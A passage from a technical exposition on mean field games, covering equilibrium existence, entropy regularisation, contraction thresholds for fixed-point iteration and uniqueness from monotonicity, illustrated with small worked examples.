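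$$\frac{m_0+2m}{2}=m+\frac{m_0}2.$$

For $m_0=1$, agents who expect an average of 1 produce 1.5, those who expect 1.5 produce 2, and so on, and no expectation comes true. The rewards are smooth and each agent's best response is unique, but the set of possible averages is the whole real line, which is not compact.

### Walls and measures on paths

Without noise, the value function can have kinks where two routes are equally good, such as halfway between two exits. When agents can move freely through space, the kinks fill a set of zero volume, so they don't matter if the population has a density. This argument fails when there are walls, because if agents want to move past a wall, many of them end up on it, and a positive share of the population then occupies a set of zero volume.

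Cannarsa and Capuani's *Existence and uniqueness for Mean Field Games with state constraints* describes the population by a probability distribution $\eta$ over whole paths inside a bounded region. Evaluating every path at time $t$ gives the distribution of positions at that time. In an equilibrium, $\eta$ is concentrated on paths that are optimal from their own starting points, given the position distributions that $\eta$ produces over time. Two agents who start at the same point may take different paths.

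Compactness now comes from the effort cost instead of from noise and bounded slopes. Suppose the effort cost is $\tfrac12|a|^2$, the game lasts one unit of time, and both rewards lie between −1 and 1. An agent who stands still gets at least −2, and one who moves gets at most 2 before subtracting the effort cost. The total effort cost of an optimal path is therefore at most 4, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the path covers a distance of at most $\sqrt{8s}$ in time $s$. The paths that satisfy this bound form a compact set, and so do the probability distributions over them.

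To show that the graph is closed, let $\gamma_n$ be optimal paths that start at $x_n$ and converge to a path $\gamma$ that starts at $x$. If some other path from $x$ were better than $\gamma$, a similar path from $x_n$ should be better than $\gamma_n$. Shifting the better path by $x_n-x$ may take part of it outside the region. Cannarsa and Capuani move that part back to the nearest point of the region and show that this multiplies the speed by at most a constant, and that the reward of the adjusted path converges to that of the original. The effort along $\gamma_n$ may drop in the limit, as it does when ever finer zigzags converge to a straight line, but it can't rise. So the reward of $\gamma$ is at least the limit of the rewards of the $\gamma_n$, and no path from $x$ is better. Any average of distributions over optimal paths is also a distribution over optimal paths, and Kakutani's theorem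 completes the proof.

### Hamiltonians with kinks

The forward equation contains $\nabla H(\nabla v)$, which may not exist if the effort cost isn't strictly convex. For example, an agent who can only move left or right at speed 1, at no cost, has the Hamiltonian $H(p)=|p|$. This function isn't differentiable at $p=0$, so the equation doesn't determine what agents do where the value function is flat.

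Osborne and Smears (2022), in *Analysis and Numerical Approximation of Stationary Second-Order Mean Field Game Partial Differential Inclusions*, replace the gradient by the subdifferential $\partial H(p)$, the set of slopes of lines (or planes) that touch the graph of $H$ at $p$ and never rise above it. For $H(p)=|p|$, the subdifferential at $p=0$ is the interval $[-1,1]$. The forward equation becomes an inclusion, which requires only that some velocity field $w$ with $w(x)\in\partial H(\nabla v(x))$ produces the population's distribution. The subdifferential consists of all averages of the velocities that optimal actions generate (and limits of such averages), so $w$ can describe a population whose members choose different optimal actions at the same place.

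Osborne and Smears study a stationary game with noise, in which agents enter inside a region and leave at its boundary. Their fixed-point map takes a velocity field and computes the population's density, then the value function given that density. It returns the set of all velocity fields in the resulting subdifferential, which is convex. Velocity fields up to a maximum speed form a compact set if convergence means only that their averages over every region converge. For example, fields that alternate between velocities 1 and −1 in ever thinner stripes converge to 0 in this sense.

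Weak convergence of the velocity fields is not normally enough to show that the graph is closed. Here, however, the noise bounds the slope of the density, so the densities converge in mean square. The value functions and their gradients then converge in mean square too, which is enough to show that the limiting velocity field is in the limiting subdifferential. The graph is therefore closed, and Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium.

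They solve one example exactly. Agents enter evenly across the middle half of the interval from −1 to 1, move only at velocity 1 or −1, and leave at either end. The running cost rises with density, and in equilibrium it is 0 in the middle half and 1 elsewhere. Agents in the outer quarters head for the nearest exit. In the middle half, the expected future cost is the same everywhere, about 0.107, so both directions are optimal. But only an average velocity of 0 reproduces the equilibrium density, so equal shares of the agents at every point there must go left and right, which no deterministic policy can achieve.

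### Entropy over a continuum of actions

Entropy removes the kink. An entropy-regularised agent who can move at velocity 1 or −1 has the Hamiltonian $\alpha\log(e^{p/\alpha}+e^{-p/\alpha})$, which is smooth, and its average velocity is $\tanh(p/\alpha)$. With a continuum of actions, an integral replaces the sum:

$$H_\alpha(p)=\alpha\log\int_A\exp\left(\frac{a\cdot p-L(a)}\alpha\right)da,\qquad \pi(a)\propto\exp\left(\frac{a\cdot p-L(a)}\alpha\right).$$

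The density $\pi$, known as the Gibbs policy, is the continuous version of softmax. It maximises expected value plus $\alpha$ times the differential entropy $-\int\pi\log\pi$. If $A$ is bounded and has positive volume and $L$ is continuous, the integral is always finite and $H_\alpha$ is smooth, even if $L$ isn't convex. In the Schauder proof, $\nabla H_\alpha(\nabla v)$ can then replace the unique best velocity.

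If $A$ is unbounded, the integral may be infinite. The agent then has no best response, because it can always gain more entropy by spreading its actions further. On the real line, the integral is infinite for every $p$ when actions have no cost, finite only for $|p|<1$ when the cost is $|a|$, and finite for every $p$ when the cost is $a^2$. Whether the integral is finite can also depend on the temperature. Suppose an action $a$ has cost $\log(1+a^2)$ and produces a velocity that is bounded in $a$. The integrand then falls off like $|a|^{-2/\alpha}$, so a Gibbs policy exists only for $\alpha<2$, whereas in a finite game the softmax policy exists at every temperature.

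Differential entropy also isn't continuous under weak convergence. For example, if $[0,1]$ is divided into $2n$ equal intervals and a policy has density 2 on every other interval and 0 on the rest, its entropy is $-\log 2$ for every $n$. As $n$ grows, these policies converge weakly to the uniform policy, whose entropy is 0. On a bounded set of actions, entropy can jump up in the limit but never down, a property called upper semicontinuity.

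For a single decision, an upper semicontinuous objective is enough, although Berge's theorem doesn't apply directly because it assumes continuity. The closed-graph argument compares a sequence of best responses with a fixed alternative. The alternative's entropy doesn't depend on the population, and the entropy of the best responses can only jump up in the limit, so their limit still does at least as well as the alternative.

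### A linear-quadratic game

When the dynamics are linear and the rewards quadratic, the Gibbs policy is a normal distribution and one can solve the game by hand. Guo, Xu and Zariphopoulou (2020), in *Entropy Regularization for Mean Field Games with Learning*, consider agents on the real line who are penalised for being away from the population's average position $m_t$. The penalty for an agent at $x$ is $\tfrac Q2(x-m_t)^2$ per unit of time and $\tfrac{\bar Q}2(x-m_T)^2$ at the end. An action $a$ adds $Ba$ to the agent's drift, and agents also drift back towards the average at rate $A$. Actions are not penalised directly, but large ones make the movement noisier. With a randomised policy, the strength of the noise is $D$ times the root mean square of the actions.

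The Gibbs density is

$$\pi_t(a\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\frac{B\,\partial_xv\,a+\tfrac12D^2\,\partial_{xx}v\,a^2}{\alpha}\right),$$

and its integral is finite only if $\partial_{xx}v<0$. Guo and colleagues try the value function $v=-\tfrac{\eta_t}2(x-m_t)^2+\gamma_t$, where $\eta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ depend only on time. Substituting it into the backward equation gives, with $k=2A+B^2/D^2$,

$$\eta_t=\bar Q\,e^{-k(T-t)}+\frac Qk\left(1-e^{-k(T-t)}\right)>0,$$

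so the integral is finite. The equilibrium policy is normal, with

$$\text{mean}\ \frac{B(m-x)}{D^2},\qquad \text{variance}\ \frac{\alpha}{D^2\eta_t}.$$

The policy's variance is proportional to the temperature $\alpha$, but its mean doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The population's average position stays at its starting value $m$ at every temperature, while the spread around it depends on $\alpha$ because random actions add noise to the movement. If $A=B=D=\bar Q=1$ and $Q=3$, then $\eta_t=1$ throughout, the policy has variance $\alpha$, and the variance of positions tends to $\alpha/3$ over a long game, whereas it would tend to zero without entropy.

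Guo and colleagues add a second term, cross-entropy with weight $\lambda$, which rewards agents for actions that others rarely take. It multiplies the mean action by $1+\lambda/\alpha$, so agents return to the average more forcefully, and it also raises the variance. With this term, whether the integral is finite depends on the population. Close to the end of the game, if the others' actions have a variance below $\lambda/(D^2\bar Q)$, unusual actions are so rewarding that the integral diverges and there is no best response. In equilibrium the variance of actions at that point is $(\alpha+\lambda)/(D^2\bar Q)$, which is above this threshold.

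Entropy doesn't always affect how the population moves. *Exploration noise for learning linear-quadratic mean field games* (2021) contrasts a model in which entropy increases the effective noise in each agent's movement with one in which it doesn't affect the structure of the equilibria. Entropy has this effect in Guo and colleagues' game because the action changes the noise. When actions change only the drift, the agent's position depends only on the average action, so randomising around that average doesn't change the population's flow.

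This is why adding entropy doesn't give Lacker's game an equilibrium. With entropy at temperature $\alpha$, agents choose a normal distribution of velocities with variance $\alpha/2$, but the average velocity is the same as without entropy. Agents who expect the final average to be $m$ still produce $m+m_0/2$, so the game has no equilibrium at any temperature. Firoozi and Jaimungal (2020) show more generally, in *Exploratory LQG Mean Field Games with Entropy Regularization*, that a regularised linear-quadratic game with several sub-populations has a solution exactly when the classical game does.

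An entropy term on actions thus doesn't make the set of flows compact. Compactness has to come from bounded velocities, as in the proof by Bayraktar and colleagues for time-inconsistent agents, from a sufficiently steep effort cost, or from a bounded region.

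## Strong regularisation: when the equilibrium map is a contraction

If the map $\Gamma=\Psi\circ\Phi$ from flows to flows is a contraction, Banach's theorem gives a unique equilibrium and a way to compute it. In a finite game with perfectly rational agents, the map is a contraction only when it is constant. A strongly convex regulariser can make it a contraction in other games too, because agents react less to any change in the flow as the temperature rises.

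### Three sensitivities

A change in the expected flow affects the resulting flow in three steps. It changes the action values, the new values change the policy, and the new policy changes the flow. Measure the distance between two distributions by the $\ell_1$ norm, and the distance between two flows or two policies by the largest such distance at any time (and, for policies, in any state). Suppose that:

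- action values change by at most $K_Q$ times the change in the flow;
- the softmax policy changes by at most $1/\alpha$ times the largest change in an action value;
- the flow changes by at most $K_\Psi$ times the change in the policy.

Multiplying these gives

$$d(\Gamma(\mu),\Gamma(\mu'))\le\frac{K_QK_\Psi}{\alpha}\,d(\mu,\mu'),$$

so the map is a contraction if $\alpha>K_QK_\Psi$. The argument needs a $K_Q$ that doesn't grow with $\alpha$. The soft Bellman recursion provides one, because a log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its arguments, whatever the temperature.

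If $\Gamma$ is a contraction with factor $c<1$, the equilibrium flow is unique, and so is the equilibrium policy, since each flow has only one regularised response. After $k$ rounds of iteration, the distance to the equilibrium is at most $c^k$ times the initial distance. It is also at most $c/(1-c)$ times the size of the last step, which tells one when to stop. The equilibrium is robust to errors in the model. If a second game's map differs from $\Gamma$ by at most $e$ at every flow, its equilibria are within $e/(1-c)$ of the first game's.

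The difficulty is that $K_Q$ and $K_\Psi$ can be very large in a long game. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities in the population's distribution. If two policies differ by at most $e$, the distance $\delta_t$ between their flows satisfies

$$\delta_{t+1}\le(1+K)\,\delta_t+e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad K_\Psi\le\frac{(1+K)^{T-1}-1}{K}.$$

This grows exponentially with the horizon $T$, or linearly if $K=0$. For the action values, let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the reward and $R$ the difference between the highest and lowest reward. A change in the flow alters each remaining reward, and it also alters the chances of reaching better or worse states. Adding these effects backward from the last step gives

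$$K_Q\le TL+\tfrac14KR\,T(T-1).$$

With $T=11$, $L=R=1$ and $K=0.1$, the bounds are about 15.9 for $K_\Psi$ and 13.75 for $K_Q$, so the guarantee requires $\alpha>219$. An agent's total reward in this game can't vary by more than 11. At temperatures this high, one action can be at most about 5% more likely than another in the same state, so the equilibrium has little to do with the original game.

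### The threshold in the left-right game

In the left-right game, if agents expect a share $p$ of the population on the left, the share that goes left is

$$f(p)=\frac1{1+e^{(2p-1)/\alpha}}.$$

This curve is steepest at $p=\tfrac12$, where its slope is $-1/(2\alpha)$, so the map is a contraction exactly when $\alpha>\tfrac12$. The product of sensitivities gives the same threshold, since $K_Q=\tfrac12$ and $K_\Psi=1$.

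Convergence slows as the temperature approaches the threshold. The error is guaranteed to fall by a factor of 1,000 within ten steps at $\alpha=1$, 38 steps at $\alpha=0.6$ and about 350 steps at $\alpha=0.51$. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the iteration still converges, because the slope reaches $-1$ only at the equilibrium, but the error after $k$ steps is roughly $\sqrt{3/(8k)}$, which is about 0.02 after 1,000 steps.

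Below the threshold, the iteration overshoots the equilibrium. At $\alpha=0.25$ the slope there is $-2$, so a small deviation from an even split doubles in size and changes sign at every step. Starting from $p=0.7$, the next five shares are 0.17, 0.93, 0.03, 0.98 and 0.02, after which they alternate between about 0.98 and 0.02. The equilibrium at $\tfrac12$ still exists and is unique, since a decreasing continuous function from $[0,1]$ to itself has exactly one fixed point, but the iteration doesn't converge to it unless it starts there.

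Cui and Koeppl prove a general version of the threshold for finite games with Lipschitz rewards and transitions. It covers both entropy-regularised agents and Boltzmann policies. If $n$ is the number of actions and the prior's probabilities lie between $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$, the map is a contraction when

$$\alpha>\frac{n(n-1)}2\,\frac{q_{\max}^2}{q_{\min}^2}\,K_QK_\Psi.$$

(For the entropy-regularised case, $\alpha$ must also exceed an arbitrary positive number fixed in advance when estimating $K_Q$.) Distances are measured in total variation, which is half the $\ell_1$ distance. In the left-right game both constants are then 1, and with a uniform prior the theorem requires $\alpha>1$, twice the exact threshold. The factor of two arises because the proof adds up the changes in all the action probabilities, whereas total variation is half that sum.

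The other two factors are also avoidable. The softmax bound of $1/\alpha$ holds for any number of actions. A prior $q$ only adds the constant $\alpha\log q(a)$ to the value of action $a$, and this cancels when comparing the responses to two flows. With five actions and a prior that makes the most likely action three times as probable as the least likely, the two factors together multiply the threshold by 90.

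### Experiments below the threshold

Cui and Koeppl use the lopsided version of the left-right game in their experiments, with twice the penalty on the right. Its unregularised equilibrium has two thirds of the population on the left. Their theorem guarantees convergence for $\alpha>1$, but they observed convergence from about $\alpha=0.7$.

A direct calculation comes close to this. The advantage of going left is $2-3p$, so the slope of the softmax map is at most $3/(4\alpha)$ in size, and the map is a contraction for $\alpha>0.75$. For $\alpha$ between about 0.73 and 0.75, the map isn't a contraction, but its slope at the equilibrium is still less than 1 in size and the iteration converges.

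They also tested rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes and a 50-step epidemic game in which 60% of the population starts infected and agents can choose to keep their distance but incur a penalty for doing so. In the epidemic game, convergence slowed as the temperature fell, until the iteration cycled instead of converging. At the lowest temperature that still gave convergence, the resulting policy was less exploitable than either uniform random choice or the policy from unregularised iteration.

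At a temperature of 0.07, Boltzmann agents in the epidemic behave sensibly. They keep their distance at first, and infections fall to a level where distancing and going out are about equally good. They stop distancing near the end because little time remains in which they could be ill.

Fictitious play, which averages the policies and flows of all past rounds, solved the lopsided left-right game without regularisation but failed in the other two games. Combining it with entropy regularisation gave better results in those two.

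Another method, called prior descent, is meant to get closer to the original equilibrium without lowering the temperature. It solves the game with relative entropy to a prior, makes the solution the new prior, and repeats. If this process converges to a policy that uses every action, that policy is an equilibrium of the original game. This is because the policy is the response to its own flow with itself as the prior, and the softmax formula leaves such a prior unchanged only if all actions have equal value.

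In the lopsided game with $\alpha=1$ and a uniform prior, the share on the left is 0.571, 0.611 and 0.634 in successive solutions, and it continues towards two thirds. The equilibrium map is a contraction in every round, because changing the prior only shifts the softmax curve and doesn't make it steeper.

Prior descent reached the exact equilibrium in the lopsided game and in rock-paper-scissors. In the epidemic it did not converge within 1,000 rounds at a fixed temperature, so Cui and Koeppl raised the temperature by a constant factor after each round. This reduced the exploitability to about 0.068, compared with 0.281 for the best result with a uniform prior.

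The method fails in their last game. Taxis with five possible actions collect passengers in two regions of a small map, and streets jam when too many taxis are in the same place. The game has about 130 million states, so a neural network had to estimate the action values. The fleet's policy oscillated between the two regions, much as perfectly rational agents do in the left-right game. A uniform random policy has an exploitability of about 35 because most states require a specific action, so a temperature high enough to stop the oscillation would make the policy perform badly. They found no temperature at which the algorithm both converged and performed well.

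### Stationary games with discounting

In a stationary game, the map $\Gamma$ takes a distribution $m$, finds the optimal regularised policy against it, and moves the population forward by one step:

$$\Gamma(m)(y)=\sum_{x,a}m(x)\,\pi_m(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a,m).$$

Anahtarci and colleagues find when this map is a contraction for agents with discount factor $\gamma$. They assume that the distribution of the next state changes by at most $K_1$ in the $\ell_1$ norm when the current state changes, by at most $2K_1$ when the action changes, and by at most $K_1\lVert m-m'\rVert_1$ when the population changes. A constant $L_1$ limits the reward in the same way. The contraction factor is then

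$$c=\frac{3K_1}2\left(1+\frac S\alpha\right),\qquad S=\frac{L_1}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K_1/2)},$$

where $S$ limits how much the action values respond to the population.

For $K_1<\tfrac23$, the factor is below 1 if

$$\alpha>\frac{3K_1S}{2-3K_1}.$$

With $K_1=0.2$ and $L_1=1$, this threshold is 4.7 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 48 at $\gamma=0.99$. Patient agents need more regularisation because a small permanent change in the population affects many future rewards. For $K_1\ge\tfrac23$, no temperature brings the factor below 1.

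Negative entropy is strongly convex but not Lipschitz, because its slope is infinite at the edge of the simplex, so the paper's claim that every strongly convex $\Omega$ is Lipschitz is false. The result still applies to negative entropy, since the contraction factor doesn't contain the Lipschitz constant of $\Omega$ and the softmax bound doesn't require $\Omega$ to be Lipschitz.

### Agents who maximise their long-run average

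As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the threshold goes to infinity, so this argument can't cover agents who care about their long-run average reward. Akbaş and colleagues replace discounting with a condition on the transitions. They assume a function $\nu$ on states, with total mass $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1, such that

$$p(y\mid x,a,m)\ge\nu(y)\quad\text{for all }x,a,y\text{ and }m.$$

At every step, with probability $\varepsilon$, the next state is therefore drawn from one fixed distribution, regardless of the agent's state, its action and the population. A difference between two agents' starting states stops mattering after about $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average, which limits its long-run effect.

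Without discounting, the action values are defined only up to an additive constant. Akbaş and colleagues therefore measure them by their span, the largest value minus the smallest. This suffices because adding a constant to all the values doesn't change the softmax either. Their contraction proof uses the same three sensitivities.

The first step is to limit the values. The reward has a span of at most $2L_1$, and the future matters for about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, so the span of the soft action values $Q_m$ is at most $2L_1/\varepsilon$. Changing $m$ to $m'$ alters both the rewards and the transitions, and the soft Bellman operator shrinks the span of any difference by a factor of $1-\varepsilon$. Together these facts give

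$$\operatorname{sp}(Q_m-Q_{m'})\le C_Q\lVert m-m'\rVert_1\quad\text{with}\quad C_Q=\frac{2L_1(\varepsilon+K_1)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The next step bounds the change in the policy by $C_Q/(2\alpha)$ times the change in $m$. The temperature $\alpha$ first enters here, since it doesn't appear in $C_Q$.

In the formula for $\Gamma(m)$, the distribution $m$ appears three times, and the proof changes one appearance at a time:

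- changing $m$ in the transition probabilities, with the policy fixed, contributes $K_1$;
- changing the policy contributes $K_1C_Q/(2\alpha)$;
- changing the distribution from which agents start the step contributes $1-\varepsilon$, because a share $\varepsilon$ of the population goes to the same places whatever the start.

The map is a contraction if the sum is below 1. This requires $K_1<\varepsilon$ and

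$$\alpha>\frac{K_1L_1(\varepsilon+K_1)}{\varepsilon^2(\varepsilon-K_1)}.$$

The threshold rises steeply as $\varepsilon$ falls towards $K_1$. With $K_1=0.1$ and $L_1=1$, it is 0.6 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, 7.5 at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 174 at $\varepsilon=0.11$. Above the threshold, the equilibrium distribution is unique, and the policy is unique in every state the population occupies.

If $K_1\ge\varepsilon$, no temperature satisfies the condition. Raising $\alpha$ removes the policy term, but $K_1+1-\varepsilon$ remains, because the population affects where agents go even when their policy is fixed. There can then be several equilibria at every temperature. Suppose there are two rooms and agents' actions have no effect. If a share $p$ of the population is on the left, each agent is there at the next step with probability $2p-\tfrac12$, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. Here $\varepsilon=0.2$ and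 $K_1=2$. Shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the left each stay the same from one step to the next, so all three are equilibria. Regularisation can't change this because it affects only agents' choices, which have no effect on where they go.

The condition is stricter than necessary, though. Akbaş and colleagues use one constant $K_1$ for the effects of the state, the action and the population, but the first of the three terms involves only the population's effect. If the transition probabilities don't depend on the population, that term is zero and a high enough temperature always gives a contraction, even when $K_1\ge\varepsilon$.

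In an example illustrating the theorem, users of a network have a good or a bad connection and choose between a stable, expensive route and a cheap one. Both routes get worse as more users have bad connections. With $K_1=0.2$, $L_1=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.68$, the theorem requires a temperature above 0.793. At $\alpha=2$ the three terms are 0.20, 0.19 and 0.32, which sum to a contraction factor of 0.71. In the computed equilibrium, about 24% of users have a bad connection.

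The iteration reached numerical precision in 20 steps, whereas a factor of 0.71 guarantees only an error below 0.0006 by then. It converged faster because congestion in this example lowers the reward and the quality of both routes by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which route agents prefer. The policy is therefore the same for every population, the true policy term is zero, and the map is a straight line with a slope of about 0.22. It is a contraction at every temperature, even for perfectly rational agents. Cui and Koeppl's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns flows from a fixed start and not this one-step update. The example agrees with the bound but doesn't test whether the temperature matters.

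Contraction also helps when the model is unknown and a simulator is used instead. If each update has an expected error of at most $e$, later updates shrink the earlier errors, so their expected total stays below $e/(1-c)$. In the routing game, Akbaş and colleagues estimated the values and transition probabilities by simulation. With 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds per update, the error in the distribution levelled off at about 0.04, 0.012 and 0.0037, so each tenfold increase in rounds reduced it by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$.

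### Several populations

When several populations react to each other, one number no longer describes the sensitivity of the map. Aydın and Başar extend the discounted stationary result to $N$ populations, each with its own rewards, transitions, discount factor and temperature. In terms of the constants above, write

$$b_i=K_i\left(1+\frac{S_i}{\alpha_i}\right)$$

for population $i$. After one update, the change in its distribution is at most $\tfrac32b_i$ times the change in its own previous distribution plus $b_i$ times the change in each of the others. These coefficients form a matrix. If all its eigenvalues are below 1 in size, repeated updates shrink every difference.

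In general there is no formula for the largest eigenvalue when $N$ is five or more, because it is a root of a polynomial of degree $N$. But Aydın and Başar only need to know whether it is below 1, and they find an exact test for that. With their constants written in terms of $b_i$, it says that every $b_i$ must be below 2 and

$$\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{b_i}{1-b_i/2}<1.$$

For one population, this is the condition of Anahtarci and colleagues, $\tfrac32b<1$. For $N$ identical populations, it becomes $b<2/(2N+1)$, so the bound is 0.4 for two populations and about 0.29 for three. Since $b_i$ is always larger than $K_i$, the condition fails at every temperature for two identical populations with $K_i\ge0.4$.

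However, two populations can pass the test together even if one would fail it alone. With $b_1=0.5$ and $b_2=0.2$, the sum is 0.89, so the test succeeds although $b_1$ is above 0.4. A single update might increase the larger of the two populations' distances by up to 25%, but the largest eigenvalue is 0.91, so the distances eventually shrink. This is enough for uniqueness and convergence, because Banach's theorem still applies if repeating the map some fixed number of times gives a contraction.

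Aydın and Başar show that if one knows only the Lipschitz constants, updating some populations more often than others doesn't relax the condition, even if each population settles before the next one moves.

### Conditions that do not depend on the horizon

For a game with a fixed start, the bounds derived above get worse with every extra time step. Aydın and Başar show that discounted games can avoid this. For one population, let

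$$k=\frac{3K_1}2+\frac{K_1S}{2\alpha},\qquad a=\frac{(1-\gamma)K_1S}\alpha.$$

The iteration converges for every horizon if some $r$ between 0 and $1/\gamma$ satisfies

$$\frac{k+a}r+\frac{\gamma a}{1-\gamma r}<1.$$

The deviation at time $t$ is measured relative to $r^t$, so $r$ sets how much deviation the argument allows at different times. The first term measures how deviations carry forward as the population moves, and the second measures how expected future changes affect current choices. A larger $r$ reduces the first term and increases the second, so the best $r$ balances them.

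Setting $r=1$ gives the stationary condition, so being able to choose $r$ never makes the condition stricter. In the example with $K_1=0.2$, $L_1=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the condition is $\alpha>4.7$ for the stationary game and $\alpha>3.7$ for the game with a fixed start, however long it lasts.

Contraction is harder to guarantee in continuous time. *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* (Yan, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies entropy-regularised agents who jump between finitely many states at rates that depend on their actions and on the population. Without discounting, the known contraction conditions for such games depend on the horizon. The paper proves that a large enough discount rate gives one condition for all horizons, and that this is also the condition for the infinite-horizon game from the same start.

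Their proof weights a deviation at time $t$ by $e^{-\eta t}$ for some $\eta>0$, which offsets the exponential growth of deviations as the population moves forward. But the weighting also allows deviations at a later time $s$ to be larger than those at $t$ by a factor of $e^{\eta(s-t)}$. Agents at time $t$ respond to these later deviations, so discounting has to be strong enough to outweigh this factor. Yan and colleagues describe the restriction on the discount rate as an artefact of continuous time, since the discrete-time result has no such restriction.

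They also estimate how fast finite-horizon equilibria approach the infinite-horizon one, so one can approximate an infinite-horizon game by solving a long finite one. The horizon-independent contraction condition is enough for these estimates in continuous time, but not in discrete time. They also bound the distance between the discounted and undiscounted equilibria over a finite horizon, for modellers who don't want to discount.

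### Overshooting and imitation

All these conditions are sufficient for a unique equilibrium, but none is necessary. In the left-right game at $\alpha=0.25$, the plain iteration cycles, but a small change to the algorithm fixes it. Instead of replacing the old share $p$ by $f(p)$, move only a third of the way:

$$p\mapsto\tfrac23p+\tfrac13f(p).$$

The slope of $f$ lies between $-2$ and 0, so this new map has slope between 0 and $\tfrac23$ and is a contraction with the same fixed point as $f$. Starting from 0.7, the share goes to 0.523 and then to 0.500. At any positive temperature, a small enough step also gives a contraction.

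In the coordination version, where agents want to be on the crowded side, the slope is positive. At $\alpha=0.25$ it is $+2$ at an even split, and there are three equilibria, with shares of about 0.02, ½ and 0.98 on the left. Taking smaller steps removes none of them, because every fixed point of $f$ is also a fixed point of the averaged map. The two uneven equilibria disappear only when the temperature $\alpha$ reaches ½.

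The two games have the same Lipschitz constants because a Lipschitz constant measures the size of a response but not its direction. A theorem that uses only these constants therefore requires $\alpha>\tfrac12$ in the left-right game too, even though that game has a unique equilibrium at every temperature. Proving uniqueness below that threshold requires using the fact that agents prefer to avoid crowds, which is the idea behind Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition.

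## Uniqueness from monotonicity or a convex potential

Agents who dislike crowds spread out, and this can rule out a second equilibrium however strongly they react to each other. Lasry and Lions expressed the idea as an inequality. *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* gives a finite version for rewards that split into two parts, $r(x,a,\mu)=\tilde r(x,a)+\bar r(x,\mu)$. The game is monotone if, for all distributions $\mu$ and $\mu'$,

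$$\sum_x\big(\mu(x)-\mu'(x)\big)\big(\bar r(x,\mu)-\bar r(x,\mu')\big)\le0,$$

and strictly monotone if the sum is negative whenever $\mu\ne\mu'$. When the population changes from $\mu'$ to $\mu$, the states that gain agents must on the whole become less rewarding relative to those that lose them.

In the left-right game, where the reward on each side is minus the share of the population there, the sum is

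$$-\big(\mu(\text{left})-\mu'(\text{left})\big)^2-\big(\mu(\text{right})-\mu'(\text{right})\big)^2,$$

so the game is strictly monotone. In the coordination version the sign is reversed. More generally, a reward that falls as the agent's own location fills up is monotone, such as the $-\log\mu(x)$ in the game of towels on a beach. A penalty of $\tfrac12(x-m)^2$ for being away from the population's average position $m$ is not. For this penalty the sum is $(m-m')^2$, because agents want to gather.

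### Adding two inequalities

Let $(\pi,\mu)$ and $(\pi',\mu')$ be two equilibria. Each policy is a best response to its own flow, so

$$J(\pi,\mu)\ge J(\pi',\mu)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi',\mu')\ge J(\pi,\mu').$$

Adding these gives

$$M:=J(\pi,\mu)+J(\pi',\mu')-J(\pi',\mu)-J(\pi,\mu')\ge0.$$

Now suppose that the transition probabilities don't depend on the population. A policy then has the same occupation measure against every flow. Write $\eta$ and $\eta'$ for the occupation measures of $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The expected reward is linear in them, so

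$$M=\sum_t\sum_{x,a}\big(\eta_t(x,a)-\eta'_t(x,a)\big)\big(r(x,a,\mu_t)-r(x,a,\mu'_t)\big).$$

The $\tilde r$ part cancels, and summing over actions leaves the Lasry–Lions sum at each time, so $M\le0$. Hence $M=0$. If the game is strictly monotone, then $\mu_t=\mu'_t$ at every time, and the equilibrium flow is unique.

Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, impose the condition directly on the last formula, which also covers rewards that don't split. They call a game strictly monotone if the sum is negative whenever the joint distributions of states and actions differ, and conclude that the equilibrium is unique. But in their model the population affects rewards only through its distribution over states. Two joint distributions with the same distribution over states but different actions therefore give a sum of zero, so no game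 with at least two actions is strictly monotone in this sense. The condition can require a negative sum only for joint distributions that differ in their states, and then only the flow is unique, as in the left-right game.

Perolat and colleagues also state that every monotone game has an equilibrium, but this requires continuity. The threshold game in which going left is rewarded only if at most half the population does so is monotone, because the reward for going left can only fall as more of the population goes left, yet it has no equilibrium. Monotonicity limits the number of equilibrium flows, but proving that one exists still requires a fixed-point theorem.

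### When the population affects transitions

If the transition probabilities depend on the population, a policy has a different occupation measure under each flow. The four terms of $M$ then involve four occupation measures, so the sum no longer reduces to the Lasry–Lions condition.

The conclusion can fail too. Add a third time step to the left-right game. An agent on a side at time 1 moves to a good room with probability equal to the share of the population on that side, and to a bad room otherwise. The good room pays 1 and the bad room 0. Everywhere agents also pay a crowding penalty of 0.1 times the share of the population in the same place. These rewards are strictly monotone. If a share $p$ goes left at time 0 and a share $g$ ends up in the good room, the advantage of left over right is

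$$(2p-1)(1-0.2\,g),$$

which has the same sign as $2p-1$. Agents therefore want to join the larger side, and shares of 0, ½ and 1 on the left are all equilibria. The rewards discourage crowding, but the transitions reward it.

### From the same flow to the same policy

With a strictly convex regulariser, each flow has exactly one best response, so two equilibria with the same flow have the same policy. The regulariser also makes strict monotonicity unnecessary. When we add the two equilibria's optimality inequalities, the penalties cancel, because the states a policy visits don't depend on the flow. If the policies differ in a state that agents reach, the inequalities are strict and $M>0$, but monotonicity gives $M\le0$. The policies therefore agree in every state that agents reach, so they produce the same flow. Since that flow has only one best response, they also agree in every other state.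 *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (Isobe, Abe and Ariu, 2024) uses this argument for relative entropy to a prior.

Suppose crowding in the left-right game lowers the reward only when a side's share exceeds 60%, so the reward on a side with share $s$ is $-\max(s-0.6,\,0)$. This reward is monotone but not strictly monotone, and every left share from 0.4 to 0.6 is an equilibrium. Adding entropy at any positive temperature leaves only the even split.

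Without a regulariser, the equilibria of a monotone game with continuous rewards and fixed transitions always form a convex set of occupation measures, as they do here. Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026) prove this in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*. The coordination version has exactly three equilibrium flows, which convexity rules out for such a monotone game.

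### How much imitation entropy can offset

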